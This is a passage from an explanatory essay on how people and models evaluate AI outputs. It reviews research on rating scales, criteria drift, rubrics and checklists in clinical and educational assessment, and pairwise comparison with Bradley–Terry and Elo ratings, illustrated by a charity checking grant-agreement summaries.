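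Research on scales only partly supports this. Much of it concerns questionnaires in which people report their own attitudes, and the results conflict. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* cites one study in which two-point scales were as reliable as five-point ones, and others in which scales became more reliable as they went from two points to three to five. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites studies in which reliability rose with the number of options, up to six, but notes that people's personal habits in using a scale can inflate reliability figures.

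There is little direct evidence on model outputs. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items, including chatbot answers and summaries, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Their average scores were highly reliable on all three scales. The researchers didn't test pass-or-fail verdicts, but they cite earlier work in which finer scales gave more consistent judgements of language than coarse or binary ones.

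Another claim in *AI Evals*, that scores require larger samples to show a difference, is doubtful. If judges use the scale consistently, scores will usually need fewer outputs than pass-or-fail verdicts, because they keep information that a verdict discards. For example, an output that improves from 1 to 3 may still fail, in which case the verdict doesn't record the improvement.

A better argument for pass or fail is that somebody has to decide whether the trustees can use the summary, and a score of 3 doesn't settle that. Asking several narrow pass-or-fail questions also recovers much of the lost detail, since five of them give a total from 0 to 5. The scale studies mostly compare single questions with few or many options, so they don't test adding up several questions.

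There is firmer evidence for asking raters to give a written reason. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, collected over 10,000 judgements from online workers on whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. They found that asking workers to support each rating with a rationale made the judgements more reliable and added almost no time once workers had experience of the task. The benefit may well carry over to judging model outputs, and the reason given for each "fail" can serve as a note in the next error analysis.

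### Criteria drift

Even people who start with a list tend to change it as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user edits them and marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those marks. In sessions of about an hour, nine developers used it to assess a model's attempts to pick out the named entities, such as companies, in 100 tweets. Seven began with criteria and two by marking outputs.

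Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them required the extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that broke this rule, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading is also how they work out what their criteria are. One participant who had started with the criteria regretted it: "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

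The developers may have changed the proper-noun rule because they realised it was needlessly strict, or because they had lowered their standard to suit the model. We can't tell which, because the study had no independent standard for the criteria. It was also small, and all the participants were experienced developers. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. That is plausible, but the sessions lasted only an hour, which is too short to show whether the criteria would eventually have settled.

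Later work suggests that drift can make judgements worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged model answers over three rounds. They reduced a long list of criteria to a few overall impressions, and their judgements shifted between rounds. They also tended to reward answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), the largest test, found less drift than its title suggests. In it, 63 researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system, and one idea written by people appeared in both rounds. The average score for that idea's overall quality rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be due to chance.

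Individual researchers were much less consistent. The ICC between their first and second scores for the repeated idea was 0.59, and one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded noise. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable, so most of the movement looks like inconsistency rather than a change of standards. But the researchers rated a fixed list of eight qualities, so the study couldn't show whether they would have added new ones, as the EvalGen users did.

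### Experts, ordinary users and models

Criteria also depend on who writes them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, collected criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had received help with nutrition or mathematics, and five models. Each person worked on three requests in one field. They wrote criteria after seeing only the request, then revised or added to them after reading three outputs. The models did the same for both fields.

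For a request about breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted the response to suggest cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and nutrition fact listed. A model-written criterion required "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars but set no limit. In general, experts supplied professional standards, lay users cared more about layout and plain language, and model-written criteria mostly restated the request.

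Some of the models' criteria contradicted the experts'. When the task was to give a student a hint, one teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, but one of the models' criteria required a breakdown of the next steps. A judge who followed that criterion would reward an answer for doing the student's work.

These were 2024 models with minimal instructions, so current ones may well write more specific criteria.

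Reading the outputs changed the experts' lists too. Before reading, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Some additions responded to real faults. One output recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, so she added a rule against them. Other additions only described what an output contained. One output began with a verdict on whether the cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then made this a requirement. Szymanski and colleagues worry that such criteria fit the particular outputs rather than the task.

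They therefore propose working in stages:

| Who | When | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Before seeing outputs | Professional standards |
| Models | Before seeing outputs | Basic requirements in the request, and clearer wording |
| Lay users | While trying out the product | Problems with clarity, layout and tone |
| Experts, if the budget allows | After seeing outputs | Errors and omissions that nobody predicted |

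Nobody has yet tested this workflow in practice, and the study didn't examine whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable or more correct verdicts.

The proposal and the advice to read outputs first can be combined, although they seem to conflict, because they find different things. A dietitian knows the limit for sugar without reading any outputs, but someone has to read them to discover that a model confuses two parties' duties. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake. *AI Evals* itself makes an exception for requirements that are clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. A sensible order is to write down the few requirements that are already certain, read outputs for other failures, and keep a new criterion only if it would matter for outputs nobody has seen yet.

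Experts can also set separate criteria for each request. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that people are bad at summing up in one number how well a long answer meets a complex rubric. It recommends that experts decide which facts an answer to each request should contain, and that a model then search the answers for those facts.

### Help with writing a rubric

People who know what they want may still struggle to describe it. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that assesses a user's draft rubric with a rubric for rubrics. GPT-4.1 scores whether the draft's criteria suit the task, its levels are distinct and its wording is descriptive. The user can ask why the draft got its score, why it didn't get a higher one and what a better version would look like.

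In an experiment, 36 people each wrote two rubrics, one for social media advertisements and one for students' speeches. A third of them used iRULER, a third saw scores on each criterion without explanations, and a third saw an overall score with a general comment. Both comparison groups could also ask a chatbot for help. A model judge then scored the finished rubrics:

| Feedback | Scored with the rubric for rubrics | Scored without it |
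|---|---|---|
| iRULER | 86.3 | 83.1 |
| Scores on each criterion | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| Overall score and comment | 78.4 | 76.8 |

The first column of scores is biased toward iRULER, because its users had received detailed coaching on the same standard that the judge applied. iRULER still leads in the second column, by a slightly smaller margin. It did not save a significant amount of time. The model judge's scores closely matched those of two English tutors, but the tutors scored essays from a separate experiment, not rubrics. No one has yet tested whether people judge outputs better with an iRULER rubric.

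Six other people wrote a rubric with iRULER, applied it to a text, and went back to revise the rubric an average of 1.9 times. One realised that her criterion for organisation also measured grammar, and wanted to narrow it to structure. Another said that applying the rubric straight away exposed its flaws, but found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the text at once.

### Fixed or revised criteria?

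It seems foolish to freeze the criteria if reading outputs keeps improving them. A fixed list also goes out of date as the model, its instructions and its users change. *AI Evals* advises repeating the error analysis after any major change and retiring checks that every output passes. It acknowledges that scores from different versions of the criteria may not be comparable, so it suggests tracking long-term progress with other measures, such as how many customers leave.

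Criteria that keep changing are little help to someone who needs to know whether this year's model is better than last year's. Revising them can also be unfair, because the first and last outputs may be judged by different standards. Teaching practice offers support for both fixing criteria in advance and revising them. Szymanski and colleagues cite advice to write rubrics before seeing students' work, so that the work doesn't influence the standard. Shankar and colleagues cite teachers who update their rubrics as common errors emerge, then regrade the earlier work.

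*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) presents different failure types for different purposes. ErrorMap uses a model to build types for a particular question, such as where one system goes wrong. ErrorAtlas is a fixed set of types for comparing many models and repeating studies.

For a single team, a practical compromise is to number each version of the criteria, record which version produced each verdict, and regrade earlier outputs when the criteria change. Suppose the charity adds its question about duties in June. With invented figures:

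| | Version 1 | Version 2, with the new question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 summaries from January | 80 pass | 66 pass |
| 100 summaries from June | 88 pass | 76 pass |

The summaries improved from January to June under either version of the criteria, but anyone who compared January's original result of 80 with June's new result of 76 would conclude that they had become worse.

Regrading takes less work with a checklist than with an overall score. The member of staff has to answer only the new question for January's summaries, because her other answers still stand. With an overall score, she would have to judge every summary again. Husain describes a tool that does part of the regrading by checking earlier records for each new failure type.

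She may also have become stricter or more lenient since January. To find out, she can answer the old questions again for some of January's summaries without looking at her first answers. Zhang, Wang and Chen made the same kind of check with their repeated idea. After they tuned their AI system to the first round of ratings, its ideas seemed to score better in the second, but the gain disappeared once they adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's score. One repeated item per person is a noisy measure, so several would be better.

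Criteria should stay fixed during a comparison. If someone choosing between two models notices a strange mistake by one and adds a question about it, the question will count against that model, while the checklist may never cover the other model's strange mistakes. It is fairer to run the error analysis on outputs from both models, then apply the finished checklist to a fresh batch from each.

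## Do rubrics and checklists improve human judgement?

Suppose the charity now has a sensible checklist. To test whether it helps, the charity would need comparable staff to judge the same summaries with and without it, and would need to know which summaries were flawed. Few studies of model outputs do this. Most give every judge the same criteria and report how well the judges agree, which doesn't show how well they would have done without the criteria.

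Specific criteria can help trained people agree with each other, especially about features that are easy to see. There is much less evidence that criteria make their judgements more accurate. In medical training, experts' overall ratings have often done as well as checklists.

### Physicians who share the same criteria

Physicians grading answers in OpenAI's medical test HealthBench sometimes disagreed even when they applied the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. In each case, usually two physicians judged one answer against one yes-or-no criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. About 77% of verdicts were passes, so two physicians would agree 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4.

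OpenAI's own figures, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, show lower agreement between physicians, at 55% to 75%, probably because OpenAI's measure gives failures as much weight as passes.

Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences in strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, though it explained 16% of the variation in whether answers passed. However, all 34 criteria came from the same project, so the study can't show how much disagreement badly written ones would cause.

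The clearest cause was missing information. Separate groups of physicians had already labelled many of the users' requests by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Users' request | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians can agree that a response should acknowledge when medicine has no settled answer, but they may disagree about what it should do when a user leaves out facts such as her age or other medicines. One may want the chatbot to ask for the missing facts, while another accepts general advice. A criterion could settle this by stating what a good output does in such cases. The gain would probably be small, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

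Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the rest to the individual case. They find that 81.8% of the variation in verdicts remains after allowing for the physician and the criterion, and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely built into the task. But the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers, which their model does not separate out. Judging by the disagreement rate, physicians' differences over the same case make up about 60% of the variation. Some of that may be physicians' own inconsistency, which can't be measured because no physician judged the same case twice.

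### A rubric for clinical summaries

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents PDSQI-9, a rubric for evaluating a model's summary of a patient's earlier medical notes. It covers nine qualities, most scored from 1 to 5. Nine specialists in medicine, software and data developed it over three rounds. Seven physicians then trained on shared examples and completed 779 evaluations, each taking about ten minutes.

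The study reports an ICC of 0.867, which is good by Koo and Li's rule of thumb. But this is the reliability of several physicians' average score, and it ignores consistent differences in strictness. A standard formula converts the reliability of an average, R, into that of a single judge, where k is the number of judges:

single-judge reliability = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

A reliability of 0.867 for five judges together becomes 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867), or about 0.57, for a single judge. This is close to the study's other overall figure, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575. Alpha is similar to kappa but can be used with scores and more than two judges. A hospital where one physician checks each summary should expect reliability nearer to 0.57 than to 0.87.

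Agreement also varied widely between the qualities:

| Quality | Average of five judges (ICC) | Agreement between judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Cites its sources | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Organised | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Useful | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Synthesises the information | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensible | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Agreement was weakest on some of the qualities that matter most to a patient, such as accuracy and usefulness, because they are harder to judge than whether a summary has citations. To check accuracy, a physician has to compare the summary with thousands of words of notes, and its usefulness depends on what she wants to do next.

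Part of the pattern comes from this set of summaries, since nearly all were comprehensible and most scored 4 or 5 for accuracy. But the overall ICC may be too high, because the researchers told models to produce some bad summaries. It would probably be lower in a hospital that used one good model.

A yes-or-no format did not guarantee agreement either. The physicians also judged whether the notes offered any opportunity to synthesise information, and they were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries. Five people answering at random would be unanimous about 6% of the time. The question left each physician to decide what counted as an opportunity.

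### Several instruments, one panel

Comparing agreement across studies is hard because the judges and outputs differ. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, avoid this problem. Five clinicians used several instruments on the same 252 chatbot answers to questions about diabetic kidney disease. These are the reliabilities for a single judge:

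| Instrument | What the judge does | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| EQIP | Marks 20 items on completeness and presentation as fully, partly or not met | 0.86 |
| JAMA benchmarks | Checks for an author, references, a disclosure of interests and a date | 0.85 |
| DISCERN | Scores 16 items, such as whether sources are clear and treatment risks covered | 0.84 |
| Global Quality Scale | Gives one score for overall quality | 0.68 |
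| Accuracy | Gives one score, using a reference based on clinical guidelines | 0.65 |
| Empathy | Gives one score | 0.55 |

This is weaker evidence for breaking a judgement into items than it first appears, because the instruments also measure different things. A judge can see whether an answer includes a date, but to give an accuracy score she must decide how much an omission matters. If the charity's checklist covered only whether each summary named the funder, stated the grant and fitted on one page, two members of staff would agree almost perfectly without looking for the repayment clause.

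Adding up scores on many items also reduces the effect of a judge's occasional mistakes, as averaging several judges does. In the kidney study, averaging five clinicians' accuracy scores raised their reliability from 0.65 to 0.90. Averaging over items may explain part of the result for EQIP and DISCERN. It is less likely to explain the result for the JAMA benchmarks, which have only four items, so the ease of those items probably matters more.

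The clinicians also marked each answer as safe or potentially unsafe, and their kappa for this single judgement was 0.85. That is high for a set in which only 12% of the answers were unsafe by majority vote, because kappa tends to be low when one verdict is so common. So people can agree well on an overall verdict. The clinicians had practised on 30 other answers and had a written reference for each question, listing the essential content and the serious errors.

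Preparation can't fully explain this, because the accuracy scores relied on the same reference. Perhaps it is easier to recognise a dangerous answer than to choose between a 4 and a 5. The comparison is rough because kappa and the ICC measure different things, but it suggests that a clear decision and a shared standard can matter as much as a long list of items.

High scores on the itemised instruments are weak evidence that an answer is safe. One chatbot, Doubao, recommended limiting fluid to as little as 600 to 800 millilitres a day at one stage of the disease, without first finding out details such as the patient's urine output or whether she had heart failure. Checking for an author, references and a date would not reveal that mistake. Yu and colleagues warn that a well-organised, comprehensive answer can still be unsafe.

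### What teachers and medical examiners found

Teachers and examiners have used these methods for much longer. *A review of rubric use in higher education* concludes that rubrics can lead to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work. It also calls for more rigorous research and more attention to validity. Giving teachers a rubric may not be enough to make their marking reliable.

Medical schools have compared checklists with global ratings, in which an examiner scores broad qualities instead of ticking off steps. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 trainee surgeons on eight simulated operations. For each operation, one surgeon scored the trainee with a checklist and then a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating.

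| Method | Consistency of trainees' scores across the eight operations |
|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.79 |
| Global rating after the checklist | 0.89 |
| Global rating alone | 0.85 |

These figures show to what extent trainees who did well at one operation also did well at the others. They don't measure how closely two surgeons watching the same operation would agree.

The researchers also tested whether the scores reflected skill. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in how far trainees had progressed in their training. Adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. The surgeons might have recognised senior trainees and rated them generously, but the pattern was very similar when the researchers used independent evaluations of the finished operations. Filling in the checklist first did not make the global rating significantly better.

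Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. Across studies of simulated medical work that used both methods, pooled agreement between examiners was nearly the same, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were still more consistent from one task to another, at 0.80 against 0.69. The two methods usually did about equally well on other tests of validity, such as distinguishing experienced trainees from beginners.

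Checklists can also produce unreliable scores. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, examiners scored videos of 22 trainee doctors. Their reliability was only 0.30 on whether the trainees performed the listed steps correctly and 0.39 on whether they performed them in time, compared with 0.49 on a broader scale of clinical competence. Among all 144 trainees, checklist scores barely correlated with scores on the competence scale (0.13). Judges have to use their own standards to decide whether a trainee opened the airway properly and soon enough, even though the checklist item sounds objective.

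#### Why an expert's overall rating can do better

A checklist usually records whether something is present, while an expert can also consider how well it is done and whether it matters in this case. An experienced surgeon may lose a point for skipping a step that the patient doesn't need. A trainee who completes every step can still get full marks, even if the work is clumsy and the steps are in a sensible order only by luck. If every item carries one point, a trivial omission also lowers the score as much as a dangerous one.

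The same can happen with the charity's summaries. Suppose one summary mentions a repayment condition in the last line, after a long paragraph about logos. It passes the check for repayment conditions, but a lawyer might still reject it because trustees who read only the first half would miss the condition. She could add a check that the most serious obligations come first, but she can't predict every such problem.

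Even so, experts' success as examiners is only a rough guide to judging model outputs. An examiner watches an operation once, and ticking boxes may distract her from it. Someone judging a model's summary can reread it, so she can form an overall view and then check each item. Surgeons have also seen many trainees at work and know what their mistakes look like, but a person judging a new model may not have similar experience with its outputs.

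Trainees and models also differ in how fluency relates to skill. A trainee who works smoothly has usually practised, so smoothness is some evidence of skill. A model can explain a wrong treatment as clearly as a right one, and Yu and colleagues note that fluent, supportive language may give unverified advice undeserved credibility. Overall impressions are therefore probably a poorer guide to a model's accuracy than to a surgeon's skill, and checks that make the judge look at the source may be more useful.

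#### Do longer checklists help?

Doubling a clinical examination's checklist from 20 items to 40 did not appear to change observers' accuracy or agreement. But in some experiments by Asgari and colleagues, where an output had to pass every check, longer checklists caused many more wrongful rejections. Extra items do less harm when a judge counts how many are met, though they still take time.

### What model judges add

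The judges in the next two studies are AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, had 12 models assess summaries and chat replies using two methods. With G-Eval, the model rated each quality, such as coherence, on a scale. With CheckEval, it answered yes-or-no questions about that quality, and the score was the share of yes answers.

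| Agreement among the 12 models | Scale | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, alpha | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Summaries, kappa | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Chat replies, alpha | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Chat replies, kappa | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The checklist questions increased agreement between the models in every comparison, although for chat replies the size of the gain depends heavily on which coefficient is used. The models' scores for summaries also moved closer to human ratings, but by much less, with the average correlation across the 12 models rising from 0.40 to 0.48.

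Lee and colleagues also asked three people to apply the checklist. Their kappa for the relevance of 100 summaries was 0.53, which is moderate agreement. This doesn't show that the checklist improved agreement, because the same people did not also score the summaries on a scale. The collection's original raters did use a scale, and Lee and colleagues put their agreement at about 0.7. But they were different people working under different conditions, so the higher figure doesn't prove that scales are better either.

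In the human test, each person answered roughly 2,000 questions to judge just 20 summaries on four qualities, or about 100 per summary. A model can do this cheaply, but few organisations could ask their staff to. Yes-or-no questions are also hard to answer about long outputs. If the first half of a report is clear and the second half is confused, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to "Is the report clear?"

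#### When a checklist is worth using

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether checklists are needed for every output. They had eight models judge each item ten times without a checklist. When the verdicts on an item varied too much, the models judged it again with a checklist that GPT-4o had written for that request.

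When the models chose the better of two answers, using checklists selectively led to a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type. It led to no statistically significant improvement when they scored single answers from 1 to 5. No way of writing the checklists was best for every model and task.

Two members of staff could try something similar by each giving an overall verdict on a summary and turning to the checklist only if they disagree. This would save time, but it would miss any error that both had overlooked, so it suits checks of quality better than checks of safety. The results for model judges don't show whether it would work with people.

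In the same study, the researchers took checklists that had moved one small model's scores away from human scores and removed individual items. Removing an item brought the scores closer to the human ones in about 40% of cases, though usually only a little. Puzzlingly, when the researchers read a sample of these unhelpful items, they found over 85% usable. Of the usable ones, 77% matched items that people had written for the same tasks.

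Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human scores were inconsistent. They may be right, since the correlation between the three experts' scores was only 0.35 on the easier tasks. But a good item can also make the verdict worse if the judge misapplies it or gives it too much weight. Misapplication is a real possibility here because the item analysis used the smallest of the models. An item that everyone considers reasonable can also make human judges' verdicts worse.

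### Are the verdicts more correct?

A checklist can make reviewers agree more often but judge less accurately. If the charity's checklist leaves out repayment, two staff members who follow it may both pass a summary that omits a repayment condition. Without the checklist, one of them might have noticed the omission.

The PDSQI-9 study comes closest to testing whether ratings of model outputs are correct, because the researchers knew which summaries they had designed to be bad. Scores clearly separated GPT-4o's summaries, written with error-free instructions, from those of two weaker models that had been told to make mistakes. Any useful rubric must be able to do this, but the test was easy, and physicians without a rubric might have noticed the difference too. The study doesn't report how many individual errors the physicians using the rubric caught.

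HealthBench and the kidney study don't show whether criteria improve human judgement either, because both use the physicians' verdicts as the standard and neither had a group that judged without criteria. In surgical training, independent evaluations of the finished operations provided a partial outside check, and global ratings did better than checklists.

A charity or hospital can run the missing test on a small scale. It would take perhaps 40 summaries, half known to be flawed and half known to be sound, and divide them into two similar sets. Every judge would assess both sets, with half of the judges using the checklist only on the first set and the rest only on the second. Comparing the catch and false-alarm rates with and without the checklist would show whether it helps the organisation's staff with this kind of output. With so few summaries, only a large difference would be convincing.

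### Novices and experts

A checklist should help a novice more than an expert, because the expert already knows what to look for. The surgical results fit this idea for experts, since experienced surgeons rated trainees about as well without a checklist as with one. Every examiner was a qualified surgeon, so we can't tell from these results whether a checklist helps novices.

The PDSQI-9 study compared physicians with one to five years of postgraduate experience and physicians with at least ten. Their scores on 48 summaries did not differ significantly, and the senior physicians were only about a minute faster. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* treats this as evidence that the rubric is reliable across levels of experience. But 48 summaries could easily be too few to detect a modest difference, and the two groups may have given similar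 scores while finding different errors. Both groups were doctors, so the result doesn't extend to patients or office staff.

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about as often on cases in their own field as on others. This is a weak test of whether specialist knowledge affects disagreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician judged.

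How much a checklist helps a novice depends on its questions. A new member of the charity's staff can answer "Does every date match the agreement?" by comparing two documents. If the question is "Does the summary give every condition on which the charity must repay money?", she knows what to search for but may not recognise a condition in legal language. "Are the obligations reasonable?" does not help her judge, and ticking "yes" would make her guess look like a finding.

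## Is comparing outputs better than scoring them?

Someone who can't decide whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4 may still see at once that it is better than another one. This makes comparison a good way to choose between two models or two versions of an instruction. People's choices also seem to be more consistent over time than their judgments of single outputs. But a comparison doesn't show whether the better output is good enough to use, and there is little evidence that people compare outputs more accurately than they score them.

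### Four ways to ask

Suppose four models have each summarised the charity's funding agreement. A judge could answer any of these questions:

| Method | Question | What one answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | How accurate is this summary, from 1 to 5? | One score |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two summaries is more accurate? | One pair |
| Ranking | What is the order of all four, from most to least accurate? | All six pairs |
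| Best–worst scaling | Which of the four is most accurate, and which is least? | Five of the six pairs |

With best–worst scaling, the judge doesn't have to order the middle two outputs, which is often the hardest part. An output's score is usually the number of times judges picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst.

A direct score depends on how strict the judge is, but a strict judge and a lenient one can still prefer the same summary. How much comparing outputs helps depends on the judges, and differences in strictness hardly mattered among the HealthBench physicians.

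### From choices to a ranking

Counting wins is fair only if every model faces equally strong opponents. Most rankings therefore use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength and assumes that

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. Leaderboards often convert these to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

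chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A is 100 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so A should win 1 / 1.56 of the time, which is 64%. If A is 400 points ahead, the odds are ten to one, so A should win 91% of the time.

The formula also predicts results for models that have not been compared directly. If A wins 64% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 64% of its comparisons with C, then A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. The prediction assumes that quality lies on a single scale, so it could fail if A usually wins by being concise and C is even more concise.

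Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any of the predictions, so a high rating doesn't show that a model's outputs are good.

### The same texts, judged in different ways

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IIS tested several evaluation methods on the same texts. They gave four models a paragraph from the institute's intranet and asked why the institute conducts listening tests. Each model wrote 20 answers, and the researchers kept one good and one bad answer per model. They selected the models (GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base) in March 2024, and all four are long out of date.

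Twenty people took part, five for each of four methods. One group scored the texts from 1 to 5, one gave yes-or-no answers about each criterion, one compared pairs and one used best–worst scaling. Written comments and interviews, which the researchers counted as a fifth and sixth method, were open to everyone. These are the overall rankings:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
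| Direct scoring | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Yes-or-no answers | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Pairwise comparison | GPT-4 | Luminous | Llama 2 | Mistral |
| Best–worst scaling | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Luminous |

Popp and colleagues write that Mistral came last under every method, but in their appendix it came second in best–worst scaling. Only the winner therefore ranked the same under every method. The changes in rank among the other three models could easily be luck. In direct scoring, for example, those models averaged 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72 out of 5, with five judges.

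The methods' agreement on GPT-4 is also less impressive than it looks, because each model's result combined its good text with its bad one. Both of GPT-4's texts were sensible, while Luminous's bad text was a list of the letters A to E and Mistral's repeated one phrase over and over, a difference almost any method would detect. The best single text came from Luminous under three of the methods and from Llama 2 under the fourth.

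To test validity, the researchers checked whether people preferred the texts that software rated as most similar to a reference answer, and people did under all four methods. But the researchers had used the same similarity scores to find the bad texts, so this result doesn't help much in judging which method is more accurate.

#### Is direct scoring the cheapest?

Popp and colleagues conclude that direct scoring is the most cost-effective method. They paid people €12 an hour and calculated how many each method would need to detect differences between the eight texts:

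| Method | Minutes per person | Cost per person | People needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 26 | €5.29 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 33 | €6.52 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best–worst scaling | 38 | €7.65 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | €12.28 | 187 | €2,297 |

Pairwise comparison cost 2.3 times as much per person as direct scoring. Its estimated total cost was 33 times as much because the researchers also estimated that it needed more people. They based the number of people for each method on the five who had tried it, which is far too few for a stable estimate. If every method needed the same number of people, direct scoring would still be cheapest, at 81% of the cost of yes-or-no answers and 43% of the cost of pairwise comparison.

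Even the difference in time depends on the design. The pairwise group made 280 choices, comparing all 28 possible pairs on ten criteria, while the direct-scoring group gave 80 scores. Each choice took about 13 seconds and each score about 20. A pairwise study with fewer pairs or criteria could be much quicker.

#### What the judges found hard

Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some resorted to skimming. People who used best–worst scaling made fewer complaints about repetition but struggled to choose the best and worst texts. Two of the five who gave yes-or-no answers wanted an option such as "partly true". All five who gave scores complained about scrolling up and down to see the text, which is a problem with the page's design rather than the method.

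Other problems affected every method. Nearly half of the participants found it hard to judge whether a text was "honest", partly because that seemed to require knowing the author's intentions. They also couldn't tell some criteria apart, such as readability and fluency. Switching from scores to comparisons does not make vague criteria clearer. Many participants also needed a supervisor to explain the task, and they said more in interviews than in the comment boxes.

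### Evidence from marking students' work

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a theory of comparative judgement in 1927, and education researchers have since used it to mark work that is hard to score, such as essays. *Comparative judgement in education research* describes how a teacher might see two pieces and decide which is "the better writing". Several teachers make many such choices, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a score for each piece.

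*A meta analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined 49 of these assessments and found that each piece needed 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies later analysed 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) and found that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, though they recommend aiming for a reliability of 0.8. With the 187 people in Popp and colleagues' calculation, each text would appear in 1,309 comparisons. Popp and colleagues wanted to detect differences between particular texts rather than reach a given reliability, but the much larger number of comparisons is another reason to doubt their cost estimate.

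The reliability figures may also be too high. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* warns that the usual coefficient can overestimate reliability when software picks the pairs adaptively or when judges apply different standards. Based on simulations, it recommends 41 comparisons per piece. Different standards are a particular concern for model outputs, because much of the disagreement about outputs comes from people wanting different things.

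Some supporters claimed that comparison is more reliable than marking with a rubric. Later research found this too optimistic for the number of comparisons studies typically used. Comparison also involves a lot of reading. If 40 summaries each take part in ten comparisons, judges make 200 choices and read every summary ten times. Three people with a rubric would read each one three times. Some of comparison's reliability therefore comes from pooling many judgements, which makes scores more reliable too, as it did in the kidney-disease study. A fair test would use the same judges for the same number of hours with each method. Popp and colleagues' experiment is too small to be a fair test for model outputs.

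### What a choice leaves out

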